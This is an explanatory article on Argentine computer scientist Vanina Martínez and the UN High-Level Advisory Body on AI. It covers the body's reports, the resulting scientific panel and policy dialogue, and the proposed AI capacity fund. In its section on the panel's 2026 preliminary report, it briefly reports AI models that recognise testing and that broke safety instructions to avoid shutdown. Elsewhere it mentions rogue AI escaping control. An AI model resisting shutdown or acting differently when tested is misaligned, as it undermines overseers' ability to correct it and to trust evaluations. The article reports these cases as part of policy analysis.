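# Vanina Martínez and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

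## Martínez's appointment and the interim report of December 2023

María Vanina Martínez is an Argentine computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA-CSIC), which belongs to Spain's national research council. In October 2023 she became one of the 39 members of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened for a year to recommend how countries might govern artificial intelligence together. The group's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared that December and set out principles and functions for governing AI, but did not propose institutions. Its final report, published under the same title in September 2024, made seven recommendations. UN member states acted on two of them in 2025 by creating a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI.

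### Career and selection

Martínez works on knowledge representation and reasoning, the branch of AI in which researchers write facts and rules in a formal language so that a program can derive conclusions from them. Her biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists her main interests as knowledge dynamics (how a store of information should change when new facts arrive), handling inconsistency and uncertainty, and the ethical and social impact of AI.

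Inconsistency is a practical problem because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose one record in a hospital database lists a patient's birth year as 1960, another lists it as 1970, and a rule allows each patient only one birth year. Strict deduction from these records would yield any conclusion about any patient. A common remedy is to consider each smallest repair of the data, here deleting one record or the other, and to accept only what holds under every repair. It still follows that the patient was born before 1980, but the exact year remains undetermined.

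She took her doctorate at the University of Maryland and did postdoctoral research at Oxford. In Argentina she was a researcher at CONICET, the national research council, and taught computer science at the University of Buenos Aires. The UN lists her as an assistant professor there, while *Vanina Martínez*, a later biography from the Inter-American Dialogue, lists her as an associate professor. The UN also lists her as a fellow in Barcelona under Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish state scheme for researchers. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a guidance report on military AI from HCSS, dates her tenured position at the institute from 2023. That year she also won a Konex Award, an Argentine prize, for science and technology.

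*Debates globales en Inteligencia Artificial y el rol de Argentina* (Porta, Scasserra and Sforzin, 2023), an interview in a journal of the National University of La Plata, gives an Argentine account of Martínez's appointment. In it, the economist Sofía Scasserra said that Argentina had put specialists forward and that the UN had picked one of them, Martínez, who had worked at Fundación Sadosky, a foundation that links Argentine computing research with industry. Scasserra added that Martínez had been chosen to represent Argentina and that the country should be proud of it.

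The UN describes her position differently. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, members served in their personal capacity, that is, as individual experts and not as delegates of a state or an employer. The two accounts are broadly compatible on how she was selected. Under the terms of reference in the interim report, the Secretary-General chose members from nominations by member states and from a public call for candidates, so a government could propose someone without gaining a representative. Scasserra also spoke of 34 experts from 34 countries, while the UN counts 39 from 33, and she linked the group to the Global Digital Compact, a separate agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024. Given these errors, the interview is reasonable evidence that Argentina nominated Martínez but poor evidence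 about her status once appointed.

The country labels added to the confusion. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the announcement of 26 October, lists Martínez under Argentina, although her employer was in Barcelona. It lists James Manyika of Google under Zimbabwe and Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, under Albania. Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, is listed under Portugal and the Netherlands, yet the Swedish Research Council's *Umeå professor new member of the United Nations AI Body* (2023) called her "the only Swedish representative". Carme Artigas was Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI when she was appointed co-chair. She remained co-chair after leaving that office at the end of December 2023, so her seat did not depend on her government post.

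Competition for the seats was heavy, though the UN's figures differ. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* presentation gives more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the United Nations page on the group gives over 2,000 nominations. The figures may count different things, since one person can receive several nominations, but neither source explains the gap.

### Mandate, members and method

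Guterres's office had suggested such a group in its 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. Under its terms of reference, the Advisory Body was to produce a first report, with a high-level analysis of options, by the end of 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024. The second could include detailed recommendations for "a new international agency". The Advisory Body was also to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect national, regional and industry prerogatives. Donors funded the work outside the regular UN budget, and a small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology supported it.

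Manyika and Artigas co-chaired the group. Its members included many academics, as well as executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, government officials from Germany and Singapore, digital rights advocates, and a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics in Rome. Martínez was one of four members the UN listed under Latin American and Caribbean countries, along with colleagues from Brazil, Mexico, and Trinidad and Tobago.

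The members had different worries about AI. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits the datasets behind AI models, complained in a Trinity College Dublin statement on her appointment that talk about AI nearly always dwells on abstract future benefits and plays down or ignores concrete harms. A handful of corporations benefit, she said, while people at the margins of society often bear the harm. Jaan Tallinn, another member, co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and funds work on catastrophic dangers. Artigas said in the UN News interview *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI* that the real existential risk was people going mad because they could no longer believe what they saw, heard or read, rather than an Armageddon of killer robots.

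The Advisory Body first met online on 27 October 2023 and in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, shortly before the interim report came out. It met again in Geneva in March 2024 and in Singapore in May. Five working groups covered opportunities, risks, interoperability, alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. The annex to the interim report lists these groups but not their members, so it does not show which she belonged to. According to the UN AI Advisory Body slides, the working groups held more than 40 meetings over the year.

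Most of the outside consultation came after the interim report. The final report lists 18 "deep dives", sessions on single issues such as open versus closed AI systems or the protection of children, with more than 500 expert participants. One of the slides gives the number of deep dives as 16. The body also received more than 250 written submissions, and 348 AI experts in 68 countries answered a survey on risk. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

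According to a notice in both reports, each "represents a majority consensus", no member need endorse every point, and the members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. Where members disagreed, the text does not always identify who held which view. For example, a passage in the final report on the social effects of personalised AI attributes one view only to "some Advisory Body members". Martínez's name on the membership list is therefore evidence that she broadly agreed with the reports, but not that she favoured or opposed binding global rules. The same applies to Birhane, although her October statement, unlike any paragraph of the reports, is her individual view.

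### The case for global governance and the five principles

The members agreed that there was a "global governance deficit". They argued in the interim report that a few companies in even fewer states develop AI and collect the rewards, because only they have the data, computing power and skilled people. Elsewhere the basic requirements are often missing, and the report cites an estimate that 2.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. Many communities in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean) had also been largely absent from discussions about rules for AI.

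The members found plenty of guides and frameworks for AI, most of which used the same words, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. But governments had not agreed on how to put them into practice. Some governments wanted binding law and others wanted voluntary measures. Definitions of AI differed, and national regulation stopped at borders that AI products cross easily. The members concluded that in many jurisdictions, governance could amount to companies policing themselves.

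The interim report's claim about exclusion rested more on assertion than on measurement. In the final report, the Advisory Body compared seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. This is good evidence of unequal participation, but it does not by itself establish that worldwide rules would work better. The Advisory Body also conceded in the final report that global governance of every aspect of AI would be "impossible and undesirable", given how far states' interests diverge.

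Five principles followed in the interim report:

1. Governance should be inclusive, "by and for the benefit of all". Every country, big or small, must be able to take part, with corrective steps for people whom technology policy has historically shut out, including women.
2. Governance must serve the public interest. The members thought "do no harm" too weak a standard and self-regulation insufficient, and called for binding norms that member states enforce consistently.
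3. Rules for AI should develop in step with rules for data. The members wanted privacy protection together with data commons, shared pools of public data for problems such as climate change and public health.
4. Governance must be universal and networked, with companies, academics and civil society working alongside governments. Existing institutions would take on part of the job, and a new organisational structure would coordinate and supervise.
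5. Governance should rest on the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

### Seven functions, from scientific assessment to accountability

The Advisory Body next described seven functions that international institutions would have to perform, but left open which institutions would perform them. It arranged the functions by "hardness", roughly how much authority over states and companies each would need, and estimated how long governments would take to set each one up.

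The softest was regular assessment of where AI is heading, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review climate research for governments. Independent experts would report perhaps every six months, with arranged access to information from companies. The members thought this could start within 6 to 12 months, but the eventual scientific panel took longer. According to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026.

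The next item was interoperability, which here means making different countries' rules compatible. A coordinating body would compare policies, spread good practice such as human rights impact assessments, and support a UN-endorsed Global AI Governance Framework. The 2025 policy dialogue developed from this part of the agenda.

For technical standards and safety, the members suggested linking the new national AI safety institutes into a network to keep their testing methods consistent, and adopting common measures of AI's energy and water use. The fourth function was to make AI easier to build and use across borders. A start-up in a developing country would benefit from shared standards for labelling and testing data, protocols for exchanging it, and clear rules on liability and disputes. The fifth was to pool talent, computing power and datasets, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory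 whose member states share equipment that none would build alone. The capacity fund in the final report addresses the same need. The members expected most of this work to take one to two years to institutionalise.

The two hardest functions had much longer timelines. The members looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety practices and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance for ways to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. They named AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers and did not rule out a "rogue AI escaping control". An emergency capacity, which might include "off-switches", would take more than 36 months to develop.

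The report is least decisive on compliance and accountability, which it covers last. It states that the members "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level, that voluntary norms might also matter, with or without binding ones, and that the UN should not be the sole arbiter. States might report on their own conduct, as they do in the UN's periodic human rights reviews, and global forums might help settle disputes, as the World Trade Organization does. The report does not specify what a binding norm would forbid, who would investigate a breach or what would happen to a state that ignored a ruling. Its table of tasks allows 24 to 36 months to bring stakeholders together to assess whether treaties or other frameworks are necessary, and to negotiate them.

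The same gap affects the report's clearest prohibition. The members declared that machines which autonomously target and harm human beings cross a red line, but their consultation questions asked how red lines could be enforced. They explained that they were not yet proposing a single model because "form follows function", and stopping there was defensible after one in-person meeting.

The consultation made the Advisory Body more cautious. According to the final report, the feedback was that states would first have to accept treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for international bodies to monitor and enforce rules on AI as a technology. Some respondents instead wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but chose not to recommend one for the time being.

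### Criticism and reply

Two civil-society organisations with a strong interest in the Global South sent detailed comments. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, submitted its text in March. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network, submitted *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) in May. Artigas gave her UN News interview on 28 December 2023, before either text existed, so she was not replying to these criticisms, but her remarks show her position as co-chair on the same points.

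APC accepted that there was a governance deficit and that the UN was a suitable home for a dedicated body, but feared more bureaucracy. It argued that UN bodies with related duties already struggled, mostly for lack of money and political commitment, and that another layer would scatter resources further. Artigas argued for the UN on the grounds that no other global entity had the authority to gather such diverse views, and that earlier discussions had stayed among a few companies and governments of the Global North. This explains why the UN should convene the talks but does little to address the worry about bureaucracy. The final report addresses that worry more directly by proposing only a small office in the UN Secretariat, not an agency, and having it draw first on existing staff and resources. Still, the seven recommendations amount to a panel, a dialogue, a standards exchange, a training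 network, a fund, a data framework and the office, which could reasonably seem like too much for an organisation short of money.

Derechos Digitales objected instead that the interim report mentioned institutions from CERN to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, without justifying their relevance to AI. The members discussed precedents at greater length in the final report and conceded that none of the scientific bodies they had looked at, including the IPCC, suited AI well enough to copy.

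The Latin American group Derechos Digitales complained most sharply about tone. It called the chapter on opportunities "techno-solutionist", meaning that it treated social and political problems as things technology could fix, and asked the Advisory Body to delete an entire box of examples and drop the idea of "AI for good". Artigas had used that phrase in December, and had called AI a very important tool for democracy. The final text partly accepts this criticism. It says that AI is "no panacea" for sustainable development, that some claims about AI in science may be hype, and that specialists should test claims of benefit rigorously. But it still gives a good deal of space to boxes on AI's promise for science and economic growth.

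The critics got more of what they wanted on human rights, at least in wording. Derechos Digitales had asked for the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to become the first principle and run through all the others. The Advisory Body left this principle in fifth place, but reported that it had drawn the strongest support in consultations and described human rights as a commitment behind every recommendation. Derechos Digitales had also wanted an explicit recommendation for human rights impact assessments at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to use, but none of the seven recommendations includes this.

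Derechos Digitales also saw a danger in interoperability. If compatible rules became the goal, a state might lose the freedom to ban a product or tax a company as its own circumstances required, and regulation could fall to the weakest common level. In the final report, the members argued the reverse, that countries would compete to regulate less without a forum that includes everyone. They kept interoperability as an aim of the policy dialogue, which would rely on shared practice and discussion and have no power to impose rules. This removes the legal threat to sovereignty, but small states might still feel pressure to conform to rules that larger ones had written.

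APC asked for concrete ways for people outside governments to take part, and for specific measures against the concentration of technological knowledge and power. The Advisory Body answered the first request by reserving part of each policy dialogue session for companies and civil society. On concentration, Artigas had already spoken of universal access to data, computing power and digital skills, and the final report takes the same approach with its capacity fund and training network. However, wider access does not necessarily make power less concentrated, since a country can rent computing time from a dominant company without weakening that company. The final report mentions competition law only as a possible subject for workshops.

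APC also wanted precaution to include stopping work on any development that passes a predefined threshold of risk. When UN News asked Artigas about the general pause that some AI experts had urged in 2023, she said that calls for a pause were "a little bit naive" and that research should speed up so that solutions could emerge. That pause was a broader demand than APC's threshold-based halt. The final report comes closest to APC's proposal in a footnote, which suggests that a UN gathering could debate prohibitions on AI systems that nobody can contain or control.

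## The scientific panel and the policy dialogue

The Advisory Body's final report of September 2024 contains seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel to assess AI for all governments.
2. A regular policy dialogue on AI governance at the UN.
3. An AI standards exchange, which would keep a register of technical standards and look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network of training centres affiliated with the UN.
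5. A global fund for AI, the capacity fund.
6. A global AI data framework, with shared principles for training data.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

The members argued for the panel and the dialogue partly from a count of which countries had joined existing agreements on AI.

### The count of 7 and 118 countries

The UN AI Advisory Body checked which of the UN's 193 member states had joined each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The initiatives were the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and the G20 each issued in 2019; a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024; and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's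 AI convention. A country counted as a party only if its own government had endorsed the text, so membership of the European Union or African Union was not enough. The body left out purely regional agreements and UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

Participation varied widely by region. Every country in the UN's Western European and Others group had joined at least one initiative, while 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean had joined none. Argentina is not among those 25 because it belongs to the G20.

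The first half of the finding is an artefact of the sample. Only G7 countries could join the G7 statement, so no other country could have scored seven out of seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, because non-members could join some of the texts, including the OECD principles. For the same reason, a score of zero does not prove that anyone kept a country out, since its government may have lacked the staff or the interest to join. The count also does not measure how much influence a country would have gained by joining.

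The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) later used the figure more broadly, stating that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions" and citing the UN's trade and development body. A sample of seven non-UN texts cannot support so broad a claim, and by 2026 every member state had been able to take part in the UN's own negotiations on AI.

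### What the Advisory Body proposed

The members wanted a panel of 30 to 50 volunteers from several disciplines, serving in their personal capacity for an initial three to five years. Candidates could be nominated by states or nominate themselves, as with the Advisory Body. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers emerged. It would mostly collect and explain existing research. UN staff would support its work, but the panel would reach its own conclusions.

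The main model was still the IPCC, the climate panel. The members credited it with giving governments a shared account of the science and steering climate negotiations towards concrete decisions. The comparison fails in at least three ways. Much fundamental AI research has moved into private companies, so assessors cannot count on finding what they need in published work. The IPCC takes several years to produce each major assessment, whereas the Advisory Body expected its own survey of AI governance to be out of date "within months". Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which would be hard to reconcile with a panel meant to be independent of them.

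The policy dialogue would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, perhaps once on opportunities and once on risks. Governments would lead one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute to the other. The members left open whether all states would attend every time or a smaller, regionally balanced group would rotate. Participants would compare policies, look for ways to make them compatible and discuss the panel's reports. They could also volunteer information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state's own agencies.

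### Why there was no AI agency

The members did not propose an agency, partly because of doubts about monitoring and enforcement raised during the consultation. Member states also had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and the members wanted something that governments could realistically achieve within a year.

The members considered the usual precedents and found problems with each. The International Atomic Energy Agency is based on a bargain in which states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and in return accept checks that they are not building weapons. Nuclear work requires specific materials, and governments control much of the supply. AI, by contrast, has a vast range of uses, its strongest capabilities are spread across companies and states, and the members expected AI weapons to be inexpensive to build and easy to hide. The UN's civil aviation and shipping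 agencies regulate mature technologies whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, which is not true of general-purpose AI.

The nuclear comparison may be stronger than the members allowed. According to the United Nations panel's preliminary report, single firms hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps in the chip supply chain, including AI chip design and the most advanced manufacturing. An inspectorate could start with those firms, but it would still struggle with models that anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them after release.

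The Advisory Body left open the option of creating an agency later. It suggested that governments might reconsider the idea if they faced the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control, contain or trace to a responsible person, company or state, or if there were signs of "superintelligence". It also conceded that a response might come too late if governments waited for such a threat to emerge. In the meantime, the panel could commission research on these thresholds, and the policy dialogue could be a place to share news of incidents.

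### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted by consensus on 22 September 2024, world leaders committed to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Minkara calls the panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation, but the dates suggest a less direct link. The United Nations press release *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) dates the final report to 19 September, three days before leaders adopted the Compact. Diplomats had presumably settled most of the text by then. The Advisory Body probably had more influence through its interim report, which had already called for regular scientific assessments, and through its briefings for member states in January, March and April 2024.

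The UN General Assembly then set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025.

| | Final report, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30 to 50, in their personal capacity | 40, in their personal capacity |
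| Appointment | State nominations and self-nomination | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints |
| Safeguards | Independent findings; balance of regions and genders | The same balance, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and at most two members per nationality or employer |
| Term | Three to five years | Three years |
| Panel reports | Annual report, quarterly digests, extra reports on new risks | One annual report, with thematic briefs if the panel wants them |
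| Dialogue meetings | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Dialogue participants | Governments, companies and civil society | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| AI incidents | States share them voluntarily | No mention |
| Dialogue results | Common understandings on putting governance into practice | A summary by the co-chairs; talks on common understandings wait for the second meeting |
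| Staff | A new AI office | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |

Governments stayed fairly close to the proposal for the panel and improved on it by adding rules on conflicts of interest, which the Advisory Body had not requested. They cut the policy dialogue much more, removing half of its meetings and its role in sharing information about incidents. The Advisory Body had intended that role as part of its substitute for an agency. The panel could still use a thematic brief to examine when an agency would become necessary, but nobody has been explicitly assigned to do so.

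The resolution also limits both institutions to non-military AI. They therefore do not cover machines that autonomously target and harm people, the subject of the interim report's clearest prohibition. Diplomats discuss such machines under a separate convention on conventional weapons.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

Guterres put forward 19 women and 21 men, as UN News (2026) reported. More than 2,600 people had applied or been nominated, and the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote.

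The United States had asked for the recorded vote. According to the UN's official summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the policy dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

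The charge of overreach against the panel is weak, because the panel assesses research and cannot regulate anything. The complaint about how its members were selected is stronger. The resolution required a public call with published criteria, and Guterres named the reviewing bodies, but this does not explain why these 40 were preferable to some 2,500 other candidates.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, citing his close links to Russian institutions and a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes him as a managing director for human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. The official summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Uruguay, speaking for the main bloc of developing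 countries, regretted that a vote had been held. The United Kingdom urged the panel to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

Neither Martínez nor any other former member of the Advisory Body is on the panel. The United Nations list of panel members and the membership annex of the Advisory Body's final report have no name in common. The panel has no Argentine member; its four members from Latin America and the Caribbean come from Brazil, Chile, Mexico, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The resolution does not bar former Advisory Body members, and the lists do not show whether any applied. The one personal link is Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who belonged to the Advisory Body and now coordinates the panel's secretariat.

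Most panel members are academics, but some work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. They bring knowledge that universities may lack, and their presence makes the disclosure rules more important. The panel elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

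The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Its members affirm broad agreement without endorsing every point, as the Advisory Body's members did.

The panel's central finding is an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make serious decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Testing is part of the problem, because developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some AI models may also recognise when someone is testing them, and in laboratory settings some have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal, will follow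 instructions.

This comes close to the Advisory Body's first threshold for reconsidering an agency, the prospect of systems that nobody can control. The panel did not draw that connection. Its mandate requires it to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It strays a little from that rule when it calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

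The panel also documented how concentrated AI has become. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in the rest of the world 13. AI also works well in only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

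The panel stressed that AI's benefits depend on local conditions. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. Evidence on jobs was mixed: American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel concluded that researchers did not yet know how AI would change labour markets or whether gains on individual tasks would add up to faster growth. It also noted that most research on AI's impacts comes from rich, English-speaking settings. The panel's geographic balance cannot correct that bias if it reviews the same literature.

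### The first policy dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first policy dialogue, a two-day meeting that opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. The panel's findings were on the agenda, and governments had only five days between their publication and the discussion. The United Nations (2026) expected more than 30 panel members to attend.

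The resolution provided for only one written result from the Geneva meeting, a summary by the co-chairs. It gave the meeting no authority to adopt rules or set up an enforcement body. It left the search for "common understandings" to the co-chairs of the second meeting, who are to consult governments and pass the result to a review of the Global Digital Compact. Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, says the second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027. The first policy dialogue is therefore better judged as the start of regular talks than as a negotiation.

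### Objections and replies

A government can ignore the scientific panel and stay away from the policy dialogue without breaking any law, since neither can bind it. The UN AI Advisory Body argued that informal arrangements can still work, citing the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force has no treaty behind it, but its members review one another, and falling short damages a country's reputation. Governments gave the policy dialogue no such reviews, so the example mainly shows what the dialogue lacks. The advisory body's members also likened the panel to the IPCC and the dialogue to the UN climate conferences, but governments negotiate at those conferences under a treaty, and the UN has no equivalent treaty for AI.

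The criticism that the process is slow is fair, but it applies mostly to governments. Eleven months passed between the Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325, and almost six more before the General Assembly appointed the panel. Once its members met, they needed only about three months to write a report. But it will be hard for a yearly report to keep up with AI. The panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, or up to three times a year. Thematic briefs between annual reports could help if the panel publishes them often. The first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

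Critics also ask why the UN should repeat what others already do. Bengio himself chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a study that the British government commissioned, and the OECD also analyses AI policy. The panel replied that other assessments have a narrower geographical or sectoral focus, or lack continuity, and that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. This is a reasonable defence of the panel's membership and audience, but a weaker one of its content, since it reviews much of the same research. The policy dialogue is harder to justify. The panel described existing summits and conferences as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", but the dialogue improves on them only modestly, since it meets for two days a year alongside one of them.

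Opposition from the United States is the most serious of these problems because the country hosts so much of the world's AI. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count* praised the 2025 resolution as a substantive step at a time when consensus is elusive. Less than six months later, that consensus had broken. The American vote did not stop the panel, which includes two American academics and can review published research without US consent. But the panel has no right to companies' unpublished data, and is less likely to get any while the US government rejects its mandate.

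Funding is a related weakness. The panel's listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic group. Neither the United States nor China is among them. The General Assembly may reconsider both mandates at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and a majority as large as February's could easily extend them. Common understandings on AI governance will be harder to reach, because they would mean little without the United States, which has most of the computing power.

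## The capacity fund

The Advisory Body's fifth recommendation was a global fund for countries that lack the means to use or develop AI. Unlike the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, it was still a proposal in late November 2026, with no reported pledges.

### Who has computing power, data and trained people

The UN AI Advisory Body traced the gap between countries to three shortages, one of which was computing power. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, and only one African country appeared in the top 300. Two countries had half of the world's hyperscale data centres, the huge sites that cloud services run on. Renting capacity is expensive, and the members knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run.

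The figure for the top 100 is rough. The members conceded that most such clusters lack the graphics processors (GPUs) that advanced AI needs. They also presumably did not count China as a developing country, given how much computing power it has.

About half of the leading health datasets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. Farming has a similar problem, because a useful model has to combine data on climate, soil and crops that many countries have never collected.

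The members gave no count of trained people by country. In a survey for the final report, about 70 experts were asked to rate 13 barriers facing poorer countries on a scale of 1 to 5. Poor infrastructure ranked first, averaging 4.46, just ahead of access to computing power at 4.44. The difficulty of training people to develop models and keeping them from emigrating came next. Lack of international governance came last, at 3.71, so the survey supports the capacity fund more strongly than it supports the policy dialogue.

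Existing aid did little to fill these gaps. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which finances work on the Sustainable Development Goals, had provided $223 million to UN bodies since 2017, but its digital stream had funded only one project, for $250,000. Companies had given the fund $83,155 in total. The members estimated the funding needed for AI at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions. That was less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023.

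### The design of the fund and the network

The members wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", which meant giving every country a minimum rather than helping it catch up with the leaders. They declined to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. The fund would pay for shared computing time, datasets, a library of models, and common tools for safety and governance. It would also pay for sandboxes, controlled settings where developers can test a system before releasing it.

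Governments and private donors could contribute money, computing time, models, data and training. Donating computing time might cost little, because machines often stand idle or go out of date before anyone has used them fully. But different kinds of hardware do not work together easily, and urgent jobs such as weather forecasts have to come first.

An independent board would oversee the fund, with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. The scientific panel could advise it. The advisory body's members wanted to draw on the experience of Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, and of the Global Fund, which pools money to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

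Part of the money would go through the capacity development network, which would ideally have at least one or two centres in each region. These centres would lend computing time, data and trainers to researchers and social entrepreneurs. They would also train public officials and offer online courses and fellowships. The proposed AI office would link the centres and help broker computing time among them. The members insisted on tackling the shortages of computing power, people and data together, since computing power without the other two is "of no value".

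They also hoped that the fund would encourage countries with different rules to develop common templates for data and models, and that working together would soften geopolitical rivalry. This is the most speculative part of the case. A fund of this size could give small states a reason to cooperate, but it seems unlikely to change the behaviour of the United States or China.

### A worked illustration

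Suppose a public university in northern Argentina wants a model that gives farmers advice in Quechua. The project and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the Advisory Body's design.

The university applies to the nearest centre in the network. The centre suggests adapting an open model that anybody can download, because training one from scratch would be wasteful. This takes eight GPUs running for 14 days, or 2,688 GPU-hours, which would cost about $8,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A cloud company has donated 2,000 hours to the fund. The fund buys the other 688 for about $2,000, and the university pays a small fee towards upkeep.

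The data cost far more than the computing time. Hardly any farming advice exists in written Quechua, so the university needs an agronomist and several speakers to record and check it for a year, which costs perhaps $60,000. A grant of computing time alone would not have covered this. Before release, the team tests the model in the centre's sandbox, for example to see whether it gives the wrong dose of a pesticide. The fund's monitors later check whether farmers have benefited.

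The fund's design does not settle how a centre would choose between this project and a rival one, or whether the company that donated computing time could use the recordings.

### The Secretary-General's options in report A/79/966

In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity voluntarily, but they did not create a fund. He replied in July 2025 with report A/79/966, published in Spanish as *Opciones innovadoras de financiación voluntaria para crear capacidad* (United Nations, 2025).

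Guterres sorted countries into five levels. At level 0, electricity and internet connections are unreliable and hardly anyone has experience with AI. At level 4, countries develop their own advanced models. Expected returns at the bottom two levels are usually too low to attract private investors, so grants have to come first. Loans and private capital become realistic only as a country moves up. Many governments also lacked a plan for spending the money. In 2024, 59% of member states had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries, 84% had none.

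He proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which could move a group of countries from level 0 to level 1 in two to four years. A level 1 country has basic computing facilities in a university or government institution, a small group of specialists, and first trials of AI in fields such as health and farming. The main options for raising money were:

- Governments and philanthropies would provide the core through ordinary voluntary contributions.
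- A consortium of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions.
- Exchanges for digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, would give a small amount from their transactions.
- Development banks would lend alongside the fund's grants.
- Donor governments would make binding pledges for years ahead, and a treasury manager would sell bonds against them to raise the money at once.
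- Creditor countries would cancel debts if the debtor invested an equivalent sum in AI capacity.

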